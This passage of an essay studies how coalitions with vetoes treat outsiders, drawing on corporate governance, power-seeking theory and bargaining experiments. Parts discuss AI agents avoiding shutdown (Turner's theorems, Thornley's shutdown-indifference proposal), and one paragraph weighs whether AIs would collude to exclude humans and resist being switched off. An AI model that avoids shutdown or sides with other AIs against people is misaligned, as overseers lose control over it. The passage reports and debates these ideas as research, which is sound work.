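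Hart and Zingales dispute the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that managers should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. A common defense of Friedman's view is that owners can then do good with their own money. Hart and Zingales agree when owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. If the damage were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would be 1 and nobody would vote for the clean action, because giving up 2 in profit to prevent 2 in damage is no better than a donation. But a lot of harm costs more to undo than to avoid. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Shareholders who dislike such killings might achieve more by having Walmart stop selling the magazines than by giving their dividends to gun-control groups.

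The outcome also depends on the voting rule. In a majority vote among equal owners, the owner with the median weight decides, so the company goes dirty if that weight is below 0.4. If each owner has a veto, as with options R and S, a single owner can stop a clean company from going dirty if their weight is above 0.4, or stop a dirty one from going clean if it is below 0.4.

### Losing the owners who care

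Concerned owners protect outsiders only while they own the company. Hart and Zingales describe how a clean company can pass to new owners even if every shareholder would vote to keep it clean.

Suppose all the shareholders have a weight of 0.9. The company stays clean and is worth 8. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 9. The bidder announces that if more than half the shares are sold, the remaining owners will have to sell at a price that values it at 8.5. If the bid fails, an owner who sold at 9 can buy back in at 8. If it succeeds, that owner has sold at 9 instead of 8.5. Selling is better in both cases, and each owner is too small to feel responsible for the result. So they all sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty action and makes a profit of $10 - 9 = 1$.

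Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company. A buyer would have to pay 10 for a business that is worth 8 once it is clean, and everyone who wants it cleaned up would prefer that someone else paid. Hart and Zingales also assume that people get no lasting satisfaction from having prevented harm. If some rich people do, a few might accept the loss.

Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". As an example, they cite the argument that hostile bidders can profit by breaking unwritten promises that earlier managers made to employees. They think changes in the United States have weakened the drift. Delaware court decisions have made it very hard to pay the last sellers much less than the first, and a defense called a poison pill effectively forces bidders to hold a vote, in which shareholders do feel responsible. Some drift may remain because many directors believe,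 wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize share value. Ballot rules have not helped either. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound leave a proposal to desegregate buses off its shareholder ballot.

### Resources and power over one another

All the owners in these models can become richer together. The members of a coalition can also all gain power over outsiders, but they cannot all gain power over one another. A reader of the essay on crowds compared this to the film *Highlander*, in which immortals fight until one is left with the power of all the others. The reader noted that "I alone shall rule" is also a convergent goal, but each agent means a different "I", so sharing the goal makes them enemies.

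Power is not always rivalrous, meaning that one person's power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will accept any toppings one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. If they instead insist on different toppings, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot block it.

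midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend a formal definition of power from one agent to several. Even in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players' power need not add up to a fixed amount. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players have settled on rock, either could win by switching to paper. Each has the power to win, given what the other is doing, although they cannot both win. This overlap disappears once the players respond well to each other, as members of a quarrelsome coalition probably would.

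A coalition's plans often change both its total resources and the balance among its members. Suppose three members each control a third of a budget of 30. A project would double the budget to 60 but leave member 1 controlling 60 percent and the others 20 percent each. Their amounts would go from 10 each to 36, 12 and 12, so all three would gain. But suppose member 1 would, with probability $q$, use the larger share to take over the coalition and leave the others with nothing. Members 2 and 3 would then expect $12(1-q)$ each, which is less than the 10 they have now if $q$ is above one-sixth. In that case they would veto the project, even though both want money. If the project instead left everyone with a third, each would have 20 and no member would be better placed to take over.

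This complicates the essay's point about resources that members can share. Ten members can use one administrator password, but any of them could also use it to lock out the other nine. Money has to be divided, but no member's share gives them much control over the others. Members who distrust one another might therefore prefer the money. A map of ore deposits would suit them even better, since they can all read it and it is little use against a fellow member.

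Rivalry within a coalition therefore gives outsiders some protection against plans that would shift the balance of power among its members, but much less against plans that would strengthen them all in proportion.

### How much power members would seek

Tarsney tries to state precisely when power is useful regardless of what an agent wants. In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power when it can give the possible outcomes a wider range of probabilities. Tarsney then considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, but whose goals are otherwise unknown.

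An agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something extra, but this isn't certain because the agent may have no use for the extra. If the position widens the agent's range of options in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, although saying that they help with every goal takes some idealization.

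The second result almost carries over to a coalition. If each member could decide how to use a gain that widens the range in every direction, the gain would appeal to every member with any preferences. But Tarsney's agent makes its own later choices, while a member of a coalition can use the coalition's new powers only in ways the other members allow.

Tarsney also proves a limit on such results. No ranking can both cover every possible pair of positions and guarantee that an agent with unknown goals will lean toward the more powerful one. The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth prefers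 the first position, because it makes a good outcome certain, while the second gives only a five-sixths chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, because it raises the chance of that outcome from a third to a half.

Two such agents with vetoes would disagree about which kind of power to seek, even if neither could use it against the other. But suppose all four outcomes are equally likely under the status quo. The first agent then has a three-quarters chance of a good outcome and the second has a one-quarter chance, so both would accept either kind of power over doing nothing. Whichever proposal came first would pass, and the agent it suited better would then veto a switch to the other.

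Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost anyone would want the power to bring about almost any outcome, unless getting it requires great sacrifice or life is already very good. In a world with many centers of power, where nobody can hope for that much and trying is dangerous, the thesis may predict little about what agents will do. A coalition can be in both situations, because its members, each with a veto, cannot expect to dominate one another but together may come close to dominating much weaker outsiders.

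Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that wanting some power is very different from seeking total control. Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals to the claim that agents will pursue them. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals and that most people like being paid, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Fewer still want to rule the world, and most would not want to even if they thought they could succeed. An argument that AI agents will disempower humanity has to show that they would seek total control, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not.

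*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and presents a set of theorems about it. In Thorstad's account, the theorems consider the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among different states of the world. Suppose an agent can either be shut down, which is a single state it can never leave, or enter a room where it can choose between two states. If the highest of the three rewards is equally likely to belong to any of these states, it will be in the room two times out of three. In this sense, most possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

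Thorstad replies by imagining "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep forever. If the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, the same argument from counting states implies that most agents will go there. Either that is right and the danger is easy to avoid, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by reassigning rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not get those values by chance. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of reassignments that favor crime, but it does not make this person more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values depend on how it learned them, and the theorems do not account for that learning.

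Scruples matter more when a coalition requires unanimity, because one member's refusal is enough to stop a plan. If each of ten members independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a plan to seize control of outsiders, all ten would accept it only about 35 percent of the time. But the members' scruples may not be independent. People who chose to join the same enterprise, or AI agents that went through the same training, may all object to a plan or all accept it. A member who objects can also sell their stake, as the shareholders did.

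Thorstad's argument is about catastrophe, but smaller harms do not require such extreme ambition. The lysine producers overcharged their customers out of an ordinary wish to make more money.

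## How members trade away their disagreements, and who is left out

Members who can pay one another can often persuade a member to drop a veto. In the earlier example, option Q gave A and B 4 each and left C worse off by 6, so C blocked it. If A and B each pay C 3, C breaks even, A and B still gain 1 each, and Q passes. When members can transfer gains one for one, as they roughly can if the gains are money, they can all agree to any proposal whose total gains to members exceed its total losses to them. An equal-weight sum maximizer applies the same test, so with side payments the committee makes the same choices as the maximizer.

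Economists know a more general version of this as the Coase theorem. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, sets out its assumptions: everyone has all the relevant information, agreements are binding, and payoffs can move freely between the parties. Under these assumptions, bargaining power usually affects only how the parties divide the gain, not what they do.

Payments also weaken a member's concern for outsiders. Option R gave each member 3 and cost outsiders 12. If C counts outsiders' losses at a weight of $w = 0.3$, R leaves C worse off by 0.6, and C's veto stops it. But A and B gain 6 between them, ten times what they need to make up C's loss. They can buy C's consent as long as

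$$12w - 3 \leq 6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \leq 0.75.$$

| Option | Veto alone | Veto with side payments |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Blocked | Passes |
| R | Passes if $w$ is at most 0.25 | Passes if $w$ is at most 0.75 |
| S | Blocked | Passes if $w$ is at least 0.1 |

If several members care about outsiders and the members can pay one another, whether R passes depends only on the sum of the weights they place on outsiders. R passes if that sum is no more than 0.75.

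Payments do help outsiders with option S, which repairs an old harm. The repair is worth 10 to outsiders and costs A 1, and C can now pay A to stop objecting. At a weight of 0.3, the committee, which did neither R nor S without payments, now does both, and outsiders end up 2 worse off overall. All of this assumes that C would accept the harm to outsiders for a large enough payment. A member who thinks the harm is forbidden will refuse any amount.

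If the outsiders had a vote, no payment could get R approved. The members gain 9 and the outsiders lose 12, a total loss of 3, so at least one person would end up worse off however the members and outsiders shared it. Outsiders without a vote could still offer the members between 9 and 12 to drop the plan. But they would have to organize and trust the members to keep their word, and they would be paying at least 9 to stay where they were. The members would also have a reason to think up more plans like R.

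Members without money can trade votes instead, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose Q also costs outsiders 12, so C's veto happens to protect them. Now add two proposals that also cost outsiders 12 each. One costs A 6 and gives B and C 4 each, and the other costs B 6 and gives A and C 4 each. Each of the three proposals fails alone. As a package they give every member $4 + 4 - 6 = 2$, so all three pass, and the outsiders lose 36.

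### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth's pizza committee seemed to show that an agent could refuse to trade one topping for another, in either direction, without wasting anything. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee misses out on contracts that would benefit all its members.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and both must approve any change of topping. Their utilities, with John's first, are mushroom (2, 1), pepperoni (3, 2) and anchovy (1, 3). Without an agreement, John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. But the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer, so before any offers arrive, John promises to allow the first swap and David promises to allow the second.

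Whether this is a good deal depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they expect 10 chances to turn mushroom into anchovy and 40 to turn anchovy into pepperoni. David would gain 2 on each of the 10 swaps but lose 1 on each of the 40, so David would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which David's promise takes effect with a probability of one quarter, so David can expect to allow 10 of the 40 swaps. On average, the contract then turns 10 mushroom pizzas into 10 pepperoni pizzas, leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged, and puts each member 10 ahead.

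A contract of this kind is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another but cannot rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell show that a committee with no such cases left behaves like an agent with a single utility function. They conclude that members have an incentive to keep signing contracts until no such cases remain. They note that this could fail if bargaining breaks down or if members disagree about which offers are coming, although people who disagree about the future can sometimes make bets that suit them both.

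This counted against a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to design AI systems that have no preference about whether anyone switches them off, and so won't use resources to influence whether it happens. The design depends on incomplete preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote, "So much for that idea". Thornley had already argued, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of the theorems people usually cite proves that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility must end up with something worse than it could have had.

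In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that John and David lose out only because they judge each swap separately. An agent that foresees both swaps would accept anchovy to get pepperoni, so it needs no contract. An agent that can't foresee the second swap will never learn what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent might plan ahead and still not know which swaps it will be offered. Thornley said such an agent could treat the future as a gamble and choose among gambles without ever picking one it likes less than another. But he conceded that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not mind filling it, since doing so would not lead to any choice the agent now dislikes. The agent may therefore complete its preferences, but nothing forces it to.

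Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of this reply. Its agent considers whole plans and picks any acceptable one that no other plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan when it had a better one, even if it is uncertain about the future. Its choices also don't gradually add up to a complete set of preferences. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water walks toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay. If options appear that the agent had never imagined, its past choices can restrict its later ones, but only up to a fixed limit. One critic objected, in the discussion of the paper, that all the restricting happens at the start, when the agent picks its plan.

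Thornley and Petersen consider a single agent. Separate people with vetoes still need a contract as well as a plan. John might accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni, but David likes anchovy best and can then refuse the second swap, so John will agree to the plan only if something binds David to it. The replies therefore support the moderation argument more strongly when it concerns goals within one mind than when it concerns partners in a firm, who have courts and written agreements.

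### Agreement for opposite reasons

Members who disagree about the future can also agree to something that makes no sense for them as a group. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some citizens hate the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to sweep it away. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but only because the two groups disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and thinks an international organization should not treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

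A similar agreement can lead a coalition to seize power. Suppose two members could take control of a group of outsiders, who would lose 20. One member would then end up in charge and gain 10, while the other would be at the winner's mercy and lose 12. If each member sees a 70 percent chance of being the winner, each expects

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 12 = 3.4,$$

and both vote for it. They cannot both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100 percent. Each of them would veto the plan if they put their own chance below 12/22, or about 55 percent. Two members with the same beliefs could never both be above that figure, so one of them would always object. But the plan passes if both are slightly too optimistic.

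In this case the committee is more dangerous than a sum maximizer. The two members together lose 2 whoever wins, so a maximizer that weighted them equally would leave the outsiders alone. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back down. Unlike the committee, the duelists risk only their own lives.

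Outsiders might be spared if the members discussed their estimates with each other. Mongin mentions a theorem by Robert Aumann about people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new estimates are common knowledge among them, the estimates must be equal. Two members who began with the same view and openly compared their odds would therefore discover the mistake. But a member may be optimistic because of a secret plan to push the other aside, and is unlikely to want to discuss that.

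Uncertainty can have the same effect as optimism. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform that will give one of them 30 and cost the other 70, depending on events. Both think the chance of the events that favor Ann could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. At 80 percent Ann expects to gain 10, and at 20 percent Bob does, so neither can be sure that the reform is worse for them than doing nothing. Together they always lose 40. If they object only when they are sure the reform is worse, neither objects, and it passes under a unanimity rule that lets the coalition act when nobody objects. Kurata and Nakamura regard this as another case of spurious unanimity, even though Ann and Bob have the same beliefs.

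### Fights over the spoils

Members with more realistic expectations may refuse to start. If both members in the power grab put their chances at 50 percent, each expects to lose 1 and vetoes it. Their distrust protects outsiders only while the members cannot make a binding agreement. If they could commit to sharing control so that each gained 3, both would vote for the grab even with realistic expectations.

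A payment in advance can sometimes replace a binding promise. In the earlier example of the budget of 30, members 2 and 3 had 10 each and could expect $12(1-q)$ from a project that gave member 1 a chance $q$ of taking everything. They vetoed it if $q$ was above one-sixth. Member 1 could offer to compensate them later, but nobody could enforce that after a takeover. If member 1 has private savings of 10, however, each of the others can get 5 up front and keep it whatever happens. They will then accept the project if

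$$12(1-q) + 5 \geq 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \leq \tfrac{7}{12}.$$

Above that, member 1 does not have enough cash to reassure them, even though the project would double what the three of them have.

*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) offers some laboratory evidence on how much the prospect of a later fight restrains people. In the experiments, allies who had defeated a common enemy could either divide the prize peacefully or fight over it. When the peaceful division was unequal, they were more likely to fight each other, and they also put less effort into beating the enemy in the first place. Letting them make non-binding declarations about the division did not solve the problem.

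The allies put less effort into fighting the enemy, but they still fought. In another experiment, reported in *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found that allies left much less of the fighting to their partners than theory predicts for selfish players, even though they had no direct contact and did not play together repeatedly. Any solidarity between them could vanish as soon as the enemy was gone, but by then it was too late to help the enemy.

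### Who ends up outside

The coalition's membership is given in all these examples, but economists who study how coalitions form try to explain it. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, define a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members but deals noncooperatively with everyone else. They ask why such groups would leave anyone out if everybody is well informed and free to sign any contract. An agreement that included everyone could avoid plans like R, which destroy more than they create, and share the savings.

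This reasoning works when there are only two parties because, as Ray and Vohra point out, they will cooperate whenever that is better for both than acting alone. It can fail with more parties, because what the others do affects those who stay out, and some may prefer to stay out. Ray describes intermediate coalitions that profit from an inefficient situation.

Suppose six identical firms make the same product at no cost, and its price falls linearly with the total amount sold. Each independent seller chooses how much to sell, and a cartel acts as one seller. If a monopoly would earn 100, then with $n$ sellers each earns $400/(n+1)^2$.

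| Arrangement | Profit of each cartel member | Profit of each independent firm |
|---|---|---|
| All six in a cartel | 16.7 | – |
| Five in a cartel, one outside | 8.9 | 44.4 |
| No cartel | – | 8.2 |

A firm that refuses to join the other five earns 44.4 instead of 16.7, provided the five stay together. Each of the five does better by staying, because it earns 8.9 that way and would earn 8.2 if they split up completely. A second firm wouldn't gain by leaving, because the remaining four would then do better to split up, leaving it with 8.2 as well.

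Customers benefit from this dispute over who stays out, because they pay a third less than the monopoly price. But the five firms could offer the sixth 44.4 to join them and still have 11.1 each, and customers would then pay the full monopoly price. Ray and Vohra conclude that permanent agreements can lead to inefficient outcomes. Renegotiation can remove the inefficiency under certain conditions, but not always when one group's choices affect another. In this example, "inefficient" refers only to the firms. Customers take no part in the negotiations, and the outcome that is efficient for the firms is the worst one for customers.

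Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that any number of people may unite into a political community because "it injures not the freedom of the rest", who remain as they were in the state of nature, without a government. Everyone who joins must consent, but the majority makes decisions after that, because Locke thought unanimous consent to every decision was "next to impossible ever to be had". People who do not join have no say at either stage, and Locke's justification depends on the claim that the union leaves them as free as before.

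The six firms show how an agreement can change other people's circumstances even if nobody touches them. A cartel's customers can still refuse the product, but they have to pay more if they want it. A political union can affect outsiders much more. Locke says one of its purposes is greater security against people who are not part of it, and he thought the first communities chose their rulers mainly to lead them in war. A community strong enough to defend itself may also be strong enough to attack, so outsiders may keep their freedom when it forms and lose it later.

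The philosopher Charles Mills argued that for most of the world the exclusion was deliberate. *The Racial Contract* (Mills 1997) describes formal and informal agreements by which Europeans and their descendants classed themselves as full persons and everyone else as inferior. The usual moral and legal rules then applied to nonwhite people only partly or not at all, and white people could exploit their labor, land and resources. Mills calls nonwhite people "the objects rather than the subjects of the agreement". As evidence, he points to papal decrees, treaties, court decisions and debates about whether nonwhite people were fully human, rather than to a single signed document. In his view, all white people benefited from the arrangement, although some did not agree to it.

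Mills's account also challenges Locke's condition. Locke says that outsiders remain in the state of nature, but Mills argues that settlers used that idea to deny that the people they met had a society. Founding a new society on their land could then seem to take nothing from anyone.

Mills adds that the contract included an agreement "to misinterpret the world", so that its signatories would not see what they were doing. In the three-option example, the members' concern for outsiders can also change. At a weight of 0.3, A and B have to compensate C for accepting R. If they persuade C that the outsiders matter or suffer a little less, the weight falls to 0.25 and C accepts R without compensation. The model cannot test Mills's broad interpretation of five centuries of history, but it does suggest why a coalition might put effort into beliefs about the people it harms.

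People disagree about whether AIs would form a coalition that leaves humans out. Some expect that several AIs, all much more capable than humans, would bargain with one another and exclude humans even if the AIs' goals differed. Unless two AIs wanted exactly opposite things, each might prefer a future run by the other to one in which people switched them both off. Others reply that AIs with different far-reaching goals would be rivals for power, and that one of them might eventually become strong enough to remove the rest. To any one AI, humans would be just another party with different goals, and they might ally with some AIs against others. On this view, there is no reason to expect AIs to side together against humans without a further assumption, such as that only humans could switch the AIs off, or that AIs could make binding agreements more easily with one another than with people. But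 any coalition could leave out humans who had nothing to offer and no way to resist, because it would not need their consent.

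## Bargaining experiments in which the deal affects someone without a vote

In the simplest laboratory experiments of this kind, two people must agree on how to divide a sum of money among three, and the third gets whatever they leave. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993), an early version of a study published in 1998, reports such an experiment with 216 students at Tilburg in the Netherlands. One student, the proposer, suggested a division of 120 points, worth 12 guilders, and had to give everyone at least 5 points. A second student, the responder, could accept or reject the proposal, while the third had no say. If the responder rejected it, all three got nothing.

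Proposers soon learned to tailor their offers to what the responder could see. When the responder could see the whole proposal, experienced proposers offered the responder about 40 points and the third student about 10. When the responder could see only their own share, the third student's share fell almost to the minimum. When the responder could see only the third student's share, proposers gave the responder less than they gave the third student.

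Proposers were more generous when the responder could see the third student's share, apparently because they expected responders to stand up for that student. But responders rejected only 39 of 540 proposals, and experienced responders never rejected one purely for the third student's sake.

However, a rejection could not have helped the third student, because it took away even the 5 points. The status quo in this game is that nobody gets anything, so a veto can punish a stingy proposer but cannot spare the third student a loss. The experiment therefore shows how members share a gain with someone who has no vote, but not how they would treat a plan that harmed that person.

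### Equal shares for the bargainers

In *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, Schwaninger (2021) gave the two bargainers equal power. Of the 144 students in the Vienna experiment, 96 bargained and 48 had no say. In each of 20 rounds, each pair had two minutes to divide 72 points between themselves and an excluded student. They could exchange unlimited offers by computer but could not talk. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing.

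In the last 15 rounds, after the students had learned the game, pairs reached agreement in 703 of 720 negotiations. They gave the third student something in 65 percent of these agreements, although they didn't have to, and nothing in the other 35 percent. The most common gift was a third of the points, in 24 percent of all agreements. When a pair gave something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts for themselves 94 percent of the time. Many students gave 24 points with one partner and nothing with another.

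Schwaninger explains this with a standard model of people who dislike inequality. Suppose the bargainers each keep $y$ points and give the third student $y_3$, which is no more than $y$. Bargainer $i$ then values the deal at

$$u_i = y - \beta_i\,\frac{y - y_3}{2},$$

where $\beta_i$ measures how much that bargainer minds being better off than someone else. The model predicts that the pair will choose the deal with the highest product of their two utilities, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution.

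If the bargainers leave the third student out, each gets 36 points and values the deal at $36 - 18\beta_i$. If everyone gets 24, each bargainer values the deal at 24 because there is no inequality. A bargainer therefore prefers the three-way split if $\beta_i$ is above two-thirds. Suppose A has a $\beta$ of 0.45 and B has a $\beta$ of 0.7, so they disagree. Leaving the third student out is worth 27.9 to A and 23.4 to B, and the product of these values is about 653. The three-way split gives $24 \times 24 = 576$, so the pair leaves the third student out, as A prefers. But if B's $\beta$ is 0.9, leaving the third student out is worth only 19.8 to B. The product falls to about 552, and the pair divides the points three ways.

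The model accounted for 79 percent of the variation in gifts. In the model, how an outsider fares depends on whether the more caring bargainer feels more strongly than the more selfish one. In the earlier three-option example, a single member who cared enough could block the harmful option R. In Vienna, blocking a selfish deal would have left the caring bargainer with nothing and would not have helped the third student, so the caring bargainer had a reason to compromise.

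Bargainers who cared about the third student were also unwilling to pay alone to raise that student's share. None of the 720 opening offers asked the student making it to give up more for the third student than the partner would. Of the 890 counteroffers that raised the third student's share, only 31 would have cost the student making the offer more than the partner. Most of those 31 merely evened out an earlier offer that had favored the student now making the counteroffer.

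This makes side payments look less helpful to outsiders than they did in theory. Option S, which repaired an old harm, could pass if C, the one member who cared, paid A to stop objecting, but the Vienna students almost never made that kind of sacrifice. People seem more willing to make it when they act separately. Schwaninger cites an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues (2013) in which two people decided independently how much to give to a third, and 36 percent gave more to make up for a partner who gave less. In a version where the two could talk and make binding pledges, they kept equal amounts in 75 percent of their agreements.

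### Choosing whom to leave out

In the Tilburg and Vienna experiments, the experimenters decided who would be excluded. Riedl and Okada (2005), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, left that decision to one of the players. This proposer could form a coalition of all three players or pick one partner and leave the third with nothing. The coalition of three always had the most money to share, and a pair had between 6.7 and 30 percent less, according to their working paper (Okada and Riedl, 1999).

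Most proposers nevertheless chose a pair, especially when a pair had nearly as much to share as all three. Depending on the amounts, between a sixth and almost a third of all participants were excluded. The maximum was a third, since a group of three can leave out only one person. *When Culture does not matter* (Okada and Riedl, 1999), another paper from the same project, found no significant difference between participants in Austria and Japan.

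Riedl and Okada attribute the exclusion to selfish proposers combined with responders who reject unfair offers. Suppose a coalition of three has 100 to share and a pair has 90. If responders would accept almost anything, a selfish proposer would include everyone and keep nearly 100. But if each responder insists on 30, the proposer keeps 40 in a coalition of three and 60 in a pair. Responders who insist on a fair share therefore protect themselves but also make it more expensive for the proposer to include anyone else.

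In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) let players respond to a rejected offer with one of their own, so refusing a deal did not leave everyone with nothing. The 108 participants played 20 rounds in changing groups of three. In one version, all three could share 300 points or any two could share 260. An equal split gave each person 100 points in a coalition of three and 130 in a pair. Coalitions of three were more common than pairs in the first round, but pairs were ahead by the second and became still more common over time. Across the experiment, over 86 percent of the 720 coalitions left someone out.

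In the other version, the outsider received a consolation payment of 100 points. Three people could share 600 points and a pair could share 460, so with equal splits each member of a pair still gained 30 by excluding the third person, who still lost 100. Yet the share of coalitions that excluded someone rose from 78 to 95 percent. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still receive something. If so, a coalition may treat outsiders worse when they are left with something, even if they lose just as much.

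First offers to form a group of three also failed more often than offers to form a pair. Without the consolation payment, players rejected 38 percent of three-person offers and 22 percent of pair offers. The difference may simply be that two people must accept a three-person offer. If each accepts 78 percent of the time, both accept about 61 percent of the time, so about 39 percent of offers fail. With the consolation payment, players rejected 65 percent of three-person offers and 17 percent of pair offers, and the need for a second acceptance cannot explain so large a gap. Some players were evidently turning down a place in the full group in the hope of joining a pair.

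Personal ties can also influence who gets left out. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, the experimenter made two of three players feel they belonged to one group and the third to another. When one of the two in the majority decided alone how to divide money, they gave less to the player from the other group than to their fellow member. There was also some evidence that minority players had less bargaining power.

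A cartel's customers are in a slightly different situation, since they can bargain with the sellers but have no part in the sellers' agreement with one another. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, from the Canadian research center CIRANO, is closer to this case. Two players had to bargain with a third, either separately or as a joint venture. In theory, only one of the two stood to gain from joining forces, so they should have bargained separately, but they often joined forces anyway. This did not significantly change their own earnings, but it reduced the third player's.

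The two players may have gained something that the experiment was too small to detect, particularly as they would have split any gain while the third player bore the whole loss. Otherwise, they hurt the third player for nothing. This result suggests that people may sometimes combine against an outsider even when they don't profit from it, whereas explanations of cartels usually assume that the members do.

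### Harming a bystander

Being left out of a windfall is different from losing money one already has. Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Coordination with third-party externalities*, studied decisions with an external cost. Two players each chose "high" or "low" without talking to each other. If both chose low, they earned 5 each and a bystander earned 4. If both chose high, they earned 7 each, and the experimenters varied the bystander's payment from game to game. If their choices differed, nobody got anything.

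People were more willing to give up earnings to prevent a large loss to the bystander than to prevent a small one or to provide a large benefit. But many ignored even large losses when preventing them meant earning less, including people who had shown concern for others when they chose between divisions of money without having to coordinate with anyone. An earlier version of the paper, *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2013), put more emphasis on this disregard for the bystander. It described the harm as having a limited effect on people's choices and reported that a large majority would harm the bystander to earn slightly more.

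A player who cares about the bystander may still choose high because of what they expect the other player to do. Suppose the bystander loses 6 if both choose high, and a player counts each unit of the bystander's gain or loss as 0.3 of their own. That player values the high outcome at $7 - 1.8 = 5.2$ and the low one at $5 + 1.2 = 6.2$, so they would rather both chose low. But if they think the other player has a probability $p$ of choosing high, choosing high is better when

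$$5.2p > 6.2(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.54.$$

Two players who both prefer to spare the bystander can therefore end up harming them, because each expects the other to be selfish. Expectations can also help the bystander, since a player who cares only about money should choose low if they are more than 58 percent sure that the other player will too.

Either player can prevent the high outcome by choosing low, so each has a kind of veto. But if the other player is sure to choose high, a player who chooses low earns nothing instead of 7 and saves the bystander 6. By the earlier rule, which divides the member's gain by the outsider's loss, a player would have to give the bystander's loss a weight of more than $7/6$, which means caring more about the bystander's money than about their own. If the players could change their choices together, each would give up 2 and the bystander would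 gain 10, so a weight of 0.2 would be enough.

This suggests that people might do less harm if they could coordinate. Bradley (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, tested this with 90 students at New York University Abu Dhabi, using the same game with a loss of 6 for the bystander. The decision-makers first stated which outcome they preferred, and 29 of the 60 chose the low one, even though it paid them less. In some sessions, both players then wrote a short message about their intentions, and the computer passed on one of the two. The messages did not significantly change their choices. However, the experiment had only 20 independent observations per condition, and a single one-way message may be too little to build trust.

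People may also harm outsiders because they have no other way to help their own group. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) let group members contribute money either in a way that benefited only their own group or in a way that benefited it just as much and also hurt a rival group. They mostly helped their own group without harming the other. This is good evidence that people who band together do not usually set out to hurt outsiders. It is less reassuring about the lysine producers, who could not have made the same money harmlessly because every extra dollar came from a buyer.

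### Unanimity and delay

None of these experiments compares unanimity with another rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected a unanimity rule to protect members but make agreement slow and expensive. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013) with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three had £20 to divide. Each member made a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then picked one proposal and counted only the votes on it. If it failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students decided by majority rule and the other half by unanimity.

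Under majority rule, 87 percent of first-round proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. Part of the difference comes from needing an extra vote, but individuals also refused similar offers more often under unanimity. People refused offers of about 30 percent of the money 48 percent of the time under majority rule and 64 percent of the time under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg think that people refused less under majority rule because they feared that the others would leave them out of a deal in the next round, which could not happen under unanimity.

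Their fear was reasonable, because in the last ten of 15 periods, 78 percent of proposals under majority rule gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, almost all proposals gave everyone at least 30 percent, so the veto protected the people who held it.

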